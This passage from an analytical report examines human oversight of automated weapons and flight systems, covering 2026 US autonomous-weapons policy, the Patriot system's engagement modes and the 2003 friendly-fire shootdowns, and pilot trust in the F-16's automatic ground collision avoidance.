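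None of these duties, as the two summaries describe them, specifically covers operators' performance. A report could list every approved weapon and where it was deployed without showing whether crews ever refused a launch. Committee staff could request override and catch rates alongside the yearly report. A classified answer would at least show them whether anyone was collecting the figures.

### The changes of 2026

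The update that the White House ordered in June has two aims that may conflict. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and also to test systems rigorously. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A battery with a working screen and veto button could meet that definition even if its crew never used either. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October, but allowed them to remain unpublished.

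Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would codify the existing review process, so a later Secretary of Defense could not abolish it by revising the directive. The draft would require human supervision, methods for operators to intervene or terminate an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

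The provisions draw mainly on a bill from two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. They also include much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his proposal as intended to keep lethal force under human authority.

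Two of the draft's requirements could produce better evidence about overrides. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an operator stops a launch against a friendly aircraft, that ought to count as a near miss. The repository could then show how many errors operators had caught, though not their override rate. The target records would show overrides only if they were matched with records of the operator's response.

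The bill was still pending on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards. A search in early December did not show whether the bill had since become law.

The Pentagon is trying to field these weapons faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a November memo aimed at reforming the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Many of these weapons would qualify for the local defence exemption, and those that do face only the ordinary approvals before fielding. If the reform removed any testing, there would be no senior review to make up for it.

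Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

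Congress must authorise a new unified command of this type. The memo sets an end-of-December deadline for discussing the proposed powers with lawmakers. According to the memo, if no legislation follows, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the work could start anyway. The Senate committee's draft separately proposes a robotics and autonomous systems command whose responsibilities would include joint training and doctrine.

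Either command could help with the human check. The services now train their own crews and could easily end up with incompatible logs. One headquarters could give them a common definition of an override and shared seeded-fault drills, and notice when units share a problem. However, the mission in the November memo emphasises rapid production, scale and cost. A commander who must meet those goals may see little reason to collect figures that could delay a weapon.

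### Human judgement or the power to override

American policy puts more weight on human judgement than on an operator's ability to override. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. Tan cites a 2016 American statement at the United Nations that the wording was deliberately vague for this reason. A January 2026 US Army War College monograph also gives more weight to human judgement across the whole engagement than to what an operator can do after activation.

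The argument is strongest for very fast weapons. The operator has 10 seconds to assess an object approaching the airfield at 500 metres per second, but the commander may have had days to choose the battery's sector, check flight schedules and mark out a safe corridor for friendly aircraft. An aircraft that follows the corridor is then safe even if the operator is distracted. Requiring a veto in those last 10 seconds could also do harm if planners rely on it for protection and take less care with the corridor.

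But the commander cannot know in advance that one aircraft's transponder will fail that night and that its pilot will stray from the corridor. The operator may be the only person who could notice. Judgement spread across planners, engineers and commanders is also harder to measure than overrides. After an accident, each of them can point to a decision that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. A programme's officials could also describe extensive human judgement in its planning even if its crews approved every proposal they saw.

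The two views overlap, because a commander's decision on whether to accept veto mode over an airfield used by friendly aircraft depends partly on how many wrong launches the crew would stop. If the crew would stop 80 percent, the commander might accept veto mode during a heavy raid. If it would stop only 40 percent, a wider corridor or a return to approval mode might be better. A commander who has only the figure from the original trial may be relying on the performance of a different crew.

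## Patriot's control mode before and after the 2003 shootdowns

The US Army has made this choice several times with Patriot, its main air and missile defence system. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use veto mode. By 2002 veto mode was the default. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. Commanders then took most firing decisions away from the crews.

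Much of this history comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) covers more than 35 years of experience with the system, including studies before it entered service and an investigation of the shootdowns. His team read non-public documents from the official inquiries. But he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a position to defend, and his account needs checking against others.

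### What the crew can set

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station in which two soldiers watch the screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television journalist's account of travelling with a Patriot battalion during the invasion, describes their jobs. An assistant selects a track with a joystick to start identifying it, and a tactical control officer makes the decisions. A battalion control centre directs several batteries.

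The crew sets identification and engagement separately. In manual identification, an operator labels each track as friendly, hostile or unknown based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a radio challenge, while in automatic identification the software does the labelling. The engagement setting determines who fires. Semi-automatic engagement is approval mode, and automatic engagement is veto mode. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described these modes in a 2024 study of automation bias.

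A battery can therefore be in approval mode while its software identifies targets. The operator must approve each launch, but may have little information beyond the software's label.

A crew can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents any launch, or abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley considers veto mode almost all or nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence the software's decisions during combat.

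### Veto mode becomes the default

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American ballistic missile defence system briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a high risk of mistakes was acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of other traffic, where it is much easier to misidentify a track.

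Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal way of fighting. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the software too "brittle" against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The guidance to crews at fielding in January 1984 was therefore not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might help in an extreme Cold War attack.

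From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for an operator to manage each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes Patriot's mode against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars as "fully automatic, operator-monitored".

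The number of Scuds Patriot destroyed in 1991 is disputed. MIT scientist Theodore Postol told Congress that it had missed at a high rate. The Army still regarded the war as a triumph for the system, and Hawley argues that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks and raised them with the people developing the system and its training, but his warnings had no effect.

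According to CSET, Army guidance from May 2002 made automatic engagement the default and stated that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The short decision time is a good reason to use veto mode against ballistic missiles, but a weak reason to trust that the system has classified the target correctly.

Meanwhile the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, though Hawley gives no figures. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at battery and battalion level. According to a postwar Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

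*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. It reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach operator training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no test checked whether they could. The operator's job had changed "by degrees" from controlling the weapon to supervising it, so there was no obvious moment to ask whether the crews were ready.

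### Iraq in March 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its classified review of Patriot in the war. The United States and four other countries deployed about 60 batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general air defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

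Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 4,500, it would have raised about nine false alarms, as many as the missiles Patriot engaged.

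Crews were already seeing false alarms before the invasion. In a command post in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers concentrate on what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan also saw false tracks, but an internal Army report later found that this information never reached the batteries supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise telling them from real ones.

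After the first real interception of the war, one soldier told Riggs that he had initially wondered whether the missile was real. At least some crews did not trust their screens completely, but they had no quick and reliable way to resolve their doubts.

### The RAF Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the public summary of the RAF's inquiry. The RAF board exchanged information with American investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

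At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its identification transponder should have answered coded radio challenges from friendly forces. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the RAF board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for a broken transponder.

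The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system picked up the Tornado. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The screen showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at the battery. A radio challenge got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen.

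The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted transponder signal that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have stopped the Mode 1 signal too.

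The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire. Waiting could also have killed the crew if the track had been a real missile. The inquiry listed their training among eight contributory factors, noting that it had not focused on recognising false alarms.

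Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than 10 seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives three minutes from the software's classification to the Tornado's destruction. That includes the interceptor's flight, so it is compatible with the British figure of a minute for the decision. Hawley's figure is harder to reconcile, unless it refers to how long the crew took rather than how long they had. The British figure is the safest to use because it comes from an inquiry with direct access to the evidence.

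It is also unclear which engagement mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but this means the battery was working without proper contact with headquarters. The Ministry does not state the engagement mode, possibly because its summaries are non-technical versions for Parliament, as its *Military aircraft accident summary* page explains.

The wording of the official findings suggests that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in approval mode. According to the British summary, the crew decided whether to engage and launched the missile, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports Central Command's conclusion that the crew "fired". CSET writes that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed an engagement in semi-automatic mode. CSET doesn't name those incidents, but there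 is good evidence that the other batteries involved were in automatic mode, which leaves the Tornado shootdown as the remaining candidate.

However, slides from an MIT course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), list the shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board also described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". A person can be said to fire in veto mode too, by letting a countdown run. Approval mode seems more likely for the Tornado, but only the full inquiry or the crew could confirm it. If the system was in approval mode, the rule that a human must agree to each launch was in force and did not save the aircraft.

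### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq. According to Riggs's unnamed sources, Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and heading for the battery. It also appeared on the battalion control centre's screens, and several batteries seemed to be tracking it. It did not resemble the false tracks crews had seen before.

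There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under the battalion were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In Hawley's account, the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

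The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft. Riggs reports that the crew could have displayed the target's flight data to check whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but no one did so before the launch. The screens then showed the target destroyed, and the crew was euphoric.

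The evidence that the Patriot was in automatic mode is much stronger here than in the Tornado case. Hawley had read inquiry documents, and Riggs's sources independently described an automated launch after the same order.

Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it meant that an equipment setting now controlled launch approval, and no one redesigned the controls to suit. While the launchers were on standby, the crew was in effect refusing every launch the system proposed. The order to make them ready removed that refusal for any track the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director approved a launch without knowing it, and a log of approvals and vetoes might not have recorded either the refusals or the approval.

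Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 review say the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself. In Hawley's 2017 account, the track was false and the interceptor found the aircraft by chance. A closer look at the flight data would probably have exposed an aircraft mislabelled as a missile, but it might not have exposed a false track, which could have shown a missile's speed.

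The inquiries also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command found two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no more detail about the violations. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley called the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that, in the end, a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

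### The F-16 and the launches that crews refused

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, so nobody was supervising it. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile about 30 miles south of Najaf, injuring nobody.

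The incident might have been less unusual than it sounds. An F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* complained that Patriot batteries regularly locked on to friendly aircraft. A radar lock is not a decision to fire, but the complaint suggests that many encounters never became official incidents.

Riggs describes two occasions when crews held fire. Minutes after White's death, his flight leader's aircraft appeared on Alpha Battery's screens as another ballistic missile. Alpha was about 100 miles farther south and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot.

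The next day, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles. Echo had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. In about a day, the battery had gone from firing at a false track to ignoring 15 tracks, and Riggs mentions no software change in that time. A crew that distrusted the system this much might also have ignored a real missile.

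These accounts are the closest thing to a public record of successful refusals, but they come from unnamed soldiers. Riggs is also inconsistent about the Tornado, saying in one place that it appeared on radar as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile. Better records may not exist, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Soldiers told him the recorders often broke down and spares were scarce.

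### What 2 in 11 measures

Hawley's 2007 review counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Engagements against friendly aircraft were therefore 18 percent of the total, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the two shootdowns involved the same kind of software, training and rules.

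Other published counts differ mostly in what they include. The Defense Science Board counts three fratricide incidents because it includes the F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot battery. SpaceNews describes the same events as two fatal accidents and a close call. In 2017 Hawley wrote that two of 11 "ballistic missile engagements" were fratricides. This is slightly wrong because the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

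The choice of denominator matters more.

| Two shootdowns divided by | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US batteries | 18% | How often a battery that fired hit a friendly aircraft |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,500 | The risk to a friendly aircraft on one flight |
| All wrong engagements the software proposed | Unknown | The share of its errors that crews failed to stop |

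The 18 percent figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and still shot down two aircraft, the figure would have been about 2 percent, even with the same number of deaths and equally attentive crews.

Neither published figure is an override rate. The count of 11 includes only engagements that nobody stopped, so it omits every launch that a crew refused. Crews caught none of the software's errors if it proposed only two wrong engagements in the whole war, but 90 percent of them if it proposed 20.

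Even with Riggs's refusals included, the catch rate depends on how false tracks are counted. If each track counts as one decision, crews refused 16 and fired on two, for a catch rate of 89 percent. If Echo's 15 simultaneous tracks count as a single decision, crews refused two and fired on two, for a rate of 50 percent. Riggs also mentions hundreds of false tracks, and nobody has published what crews did about most of them.

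### Firing authority moves to the Air Force

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence, and required its controlling authority to approve each engagement. Trench Art reports that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. Both measures may have applied. If Riggs is right that Echo Battery could still fire the next day, the restrictions took at least a day to reach every unit.

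The new rule would have made the Tornado accident much harder to repeat, because someone with a wider view of the airspace would have to approve the launch. It also weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot batteries made no more launches in that phase of the war, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so their ability to get permission in time was not tested.

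The Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017. Any override rate from those years would have to include the requests that Air Force controllers refused.

### Misplaced trust and other causes

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's investigation. In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and observed training.

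They concluded that designers had automated tasks without working out what operators would still have to do, and that the Army had then taught crews to trust the automated system. Hawley calls the operators' behaviour automation bias but puts most of the responsibility on developers, trainers and commanders. Official boards made similar criticisms. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that an Army board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, and that inquiry reports criticised "rote drills".

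The Defense Science Board listed a wider range of problems. The first was the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The second was that the different air defence systems shared information badly, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but this war had thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

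Poor identification explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The RAF inquiry found that a transponder reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch of the missile at the Tornado. If Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 is right, the radar was tracking something that did not exist, so no transponder could have replied. Misplaced trust could have contributed to both accidents, but the evidence for it is less direct. Nobody measured how often these crews checked the software's labels, and a soldier who sees a missile coming straight at the battery may fire even with little trust in the software.

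McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, re-examined the Tornado accident by looking for unsafe interactions between parts of a system. The method is meant to explain why each decision made sense to the people involved, and it assumes that systems can drift towards greater risk over time. This suits Patriot's history better than a search for one culprit, because although the Tornado's transponder failed that night, the Army had spent the previous decade reducing the chance that a crew would recognise the resulting error.

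Hawley's emphasis on the operators is still useful because an army can change their training before the next technical fault appears. But training is not a substitute for working transponders, shared radar pictures and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended both better identification and more operator control.

### Training reforms and tests of the upgrades

The Army at first distrusted automation, and its July 2003 lessons-learned briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid batteries working on their own. Engineers then prepared a large software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. The Army also tried adding a fire coordination centre to each battalion command post so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two soldiers in a van.

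Training for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley and Mares found that it had gone seriously wrong. The unit completed the scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. Anyone checking only whether the events were completed could therefore have missed that operators were not ready.

Hawley wrote in his 2007 review that fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He gives no numbers, and test scenarios are often harder than ordinary duty, so this does not show that crews using the update would have shot down more aircraft in service. The poor training also made it difficult to judge whether the software or the crew was at fault. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the update than the existing standard provided. Even so, those who requested its release to units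 mostly ignored these problems.

Test officials tended to treat soldiers' performance as secondary and to assess it with questionnaires. Hawley objected that operators new to a system may not know what they are missing.

By 2017 the Army had made some lasting changes. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Operational tests of software upgrades continued to produce incidents like those in Iraq, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley again published no rate, so we cannot tell whether such incidents had become less common.

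Rehearsing the accidents of 2003 could also become another rote drill. A crew might learn to recognise a Tornado with a broken transponder and still miss a different error. The Defense Science Board wanted training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares warned that even these would need to represent a whole class of possible errors. They also warned that operators had to avoid both blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust of it.

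### The case for automatic mode

Hawley would keep veto mode. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, crews who must approve every launch may be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through because nobody approved a launch in time. Operators who supervise too closely can do similar harm by restricting the software too much. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

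He objects to using the mode without regard to the situation or the crew. He wants users to accept that the software is fallible and to learn from experience when to trust it. He also wants longer training built around difficult cases, and a development process that lets engineers redesign the system after they see people use it. He argues that without a well-trained crew, an operator at the console makes little difference and the system is fully automatic in practice.

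The hardest case is an attack in which ballistic missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air together. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missile and air defence at the same time. Under a compromise that uses veto mode for ballistic missiles and approval mode for everything else, the software's classification determines which tracks need approval. Echo Battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles when it killed Lieutenant White. Once the software had labelled the false track a ballistic missile, only the standby setting prevented a launch, and the tactical director removed it without meaning to fire.

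## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Researchers studying the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) questioned test pilots before the US Air Force fielded it in 2014, then interviewed ordinary pilots during its first year in service. Hawley's team, by contrast, began its interviews about Patriot the year after the shootdowns, so it had to reconstruct how far crews had trusted it.

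Auto-GCAS takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and gives the controls back. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. The company's page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions of this kind. The system works in veto mode, since it acts unless the pilot stops it.

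### From prediction to handover

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. The software uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then projects its flight path and compares it with the height of the ground ahead. It also models the escape manoeuvre, adding a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model itself. If the aircraft is about to run out of room for that manoeuvre, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

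Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows, and the automatic pull-up starts when they meet. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first, and then the system doesn't activate. A count of activations would therefore leave out some close calls.

Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off in flight and can override unwanted pull-ups, or "fly-ups". The test team at first let pilots override it at any time because the pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. A page from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the programme, as saying that in some tests a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height. The team concluded that total override authority would reduce protection. Even a brief override near the ground can therefore cause a crash.

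### The 1.5-second limit

The designers wanted the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes rather than have it interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, testers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests used time. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull would still clear the ground. At 650 knots, an aircraft covers about 500 metres in that time.

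This limit rules out a warning system. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time will come early enough to annoy the pilot. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only an automatic recovery can avoid nuisance activations. The F-16's history supports them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft had received six different manual warning systems, which pilots often ignored or switched off, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

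### Why fielding took 30 years

Work on the system began in the early 1980s. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a presentation by Air Force and Army researchers, blames "fierce resistance from the pilot community" for the long delay. Some of the resistance was cultural. Interviewees in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) described a belief within the Air Force that ground collisions weed out weak pilots, so good ones would not need the system. There was also gossip that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed were fitted with it.

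Distrust was only one cause. The first version had no digital terrain map, and in 1996 the programme ran out of Air Force money and had to look for foreign partners. Combat systems also tended to get funding ahead of safety systems.

Bad statistics also delayed the system. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account by Shapiro, reports that officials halted the programme because of data on how often disoriented pilots flew into the ground. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had been given had no denominators. He added flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure. He later argued for the system, which helped get it approved.

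Test flights ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate was 0.18 percent if every fly-up counts as an independent test, or almost 3 percent if each flight counts as only one. Engineers kept adjusting the software to widen its protection and reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the testing took place.

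### Test pilots and engineers

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, who had all flown with Auto-GCAS at least once. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and gave interviews, and the researchers watched test missions and joined the pilots at meals and conferences.

Eleven pilots plotted their initial and current trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most had trusted it too little at first. With experience, their trust rose to slightly below the system's perceived ability. The pilots called this gap healthy scepticism and said their training had taught it. Those with the least exposure were the least comfortable with a high level of automation.

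*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) examined what led the same 15 pilots to trust the system. Freedom from false alarms mattered most. Pilots also valued having seen the system work, the marks that showed when it was about to act, and a manoeuvre that matched their training.

Three of the 15 pilots thought that Auto-GCAS would change how people fly, and one admitted to having felt more comfortable flying lower with it. For that reason, the pilots disagreed about the marks on the display. Some wanted them on by default so that pilots could recover by themselves, while others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could get.

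Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of the system's engineers and interviewed 12. The engineers' trust followed a similar course. It was too low at first and rose as test data came in, but remained slightly too low.

These are small groups of people who had worked on the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favourable. The pilots also drew their starting points from memory, after they had come to trust the system, so they may have exaggerated their earlier doubts.

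### Pilots in service

Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, described a planned four-year follow-up study of ordinary F-16 pilots, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported on the first year. They asked pilots in semi-structured interviews how their opinions had formed and changed, what stories they had heard, how well they understood the system and whether it affected their flying. They found influences that raised trust and others that lowered it, but concluded overall that the system saved lives and aircraft and that pilots generally received it well.

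Nate Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, interviewed current and former colleagues for *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016). One said that early in the system's service, many pilots complained about fly-ups during strafing, when the aircraft dives to fire its gun at the ground. According to this pilot, the system intervened when an attack was too slow and shallow or too fast and steep, but not when the pilot flew the correct profile. If so, some of the "nuisance" activations were responses to attacks that left little margin for error.

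*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Pilots who found the system more useful reported using it more, and the relationship was strong. Ease of use had a weaker link with how useful they found it. The survey cannot show that finding the system useful led pilots to use it more, because pilots who leave it on also have more chances to see it work. Use was also self-reported, and a pilot who switches the system off for certain missions may not say so.

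Pilots therefore still viewed the system favourably after it moved from trials to service, at least at first. It is harder to say whether any individual's trust rose or fell, because the test pilots and the squadron pilots were different people, and an interview, a graph and a questionnaire do not share a scale.

### What the counts include

The public totals of aircraft and lives saved differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that the head of Lockheed's Israeli division had repeated the company's figures as minimums. Those figures may be out of date, because the Lockheed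 page that gives them still describes a fielding planned for June 2019 as a future event.

| Measure | Public figure |
|---|---|
| Automatic fly-ups in testing to 2010 | 1,670 in 103 flights (Shapiro) |
| Activations in service | No figure found |
| Nuisance activations | 3 in 1,000 flight hours, one test squadron (Jaros) |
| Pilot overrides in service | No figure found |
| Time switched off | No figure found |
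| Aircraft saved | 12 (Lockheed Martin) or 11 (Air Force Research Laboratory) |
| Lives saved | 13 or 12, from the same sources |

Calculating an override rate requires the numbers of activations and overrides, which are missing. The Air Force may well have these numbers, since the aircraft record enough data for investigators to reconstruct each save.

The nuisance figure comes from one unnamed pilot's recollection. Even if it is exact, three events are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 hours, and a test squadron flies differently from an ordinary one. The figure still allows a rough comparison. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, a rate of three per 1,000 hours would produce 360 nuisance activations a year, against about one save, so nearly every activation would be unnecessary.

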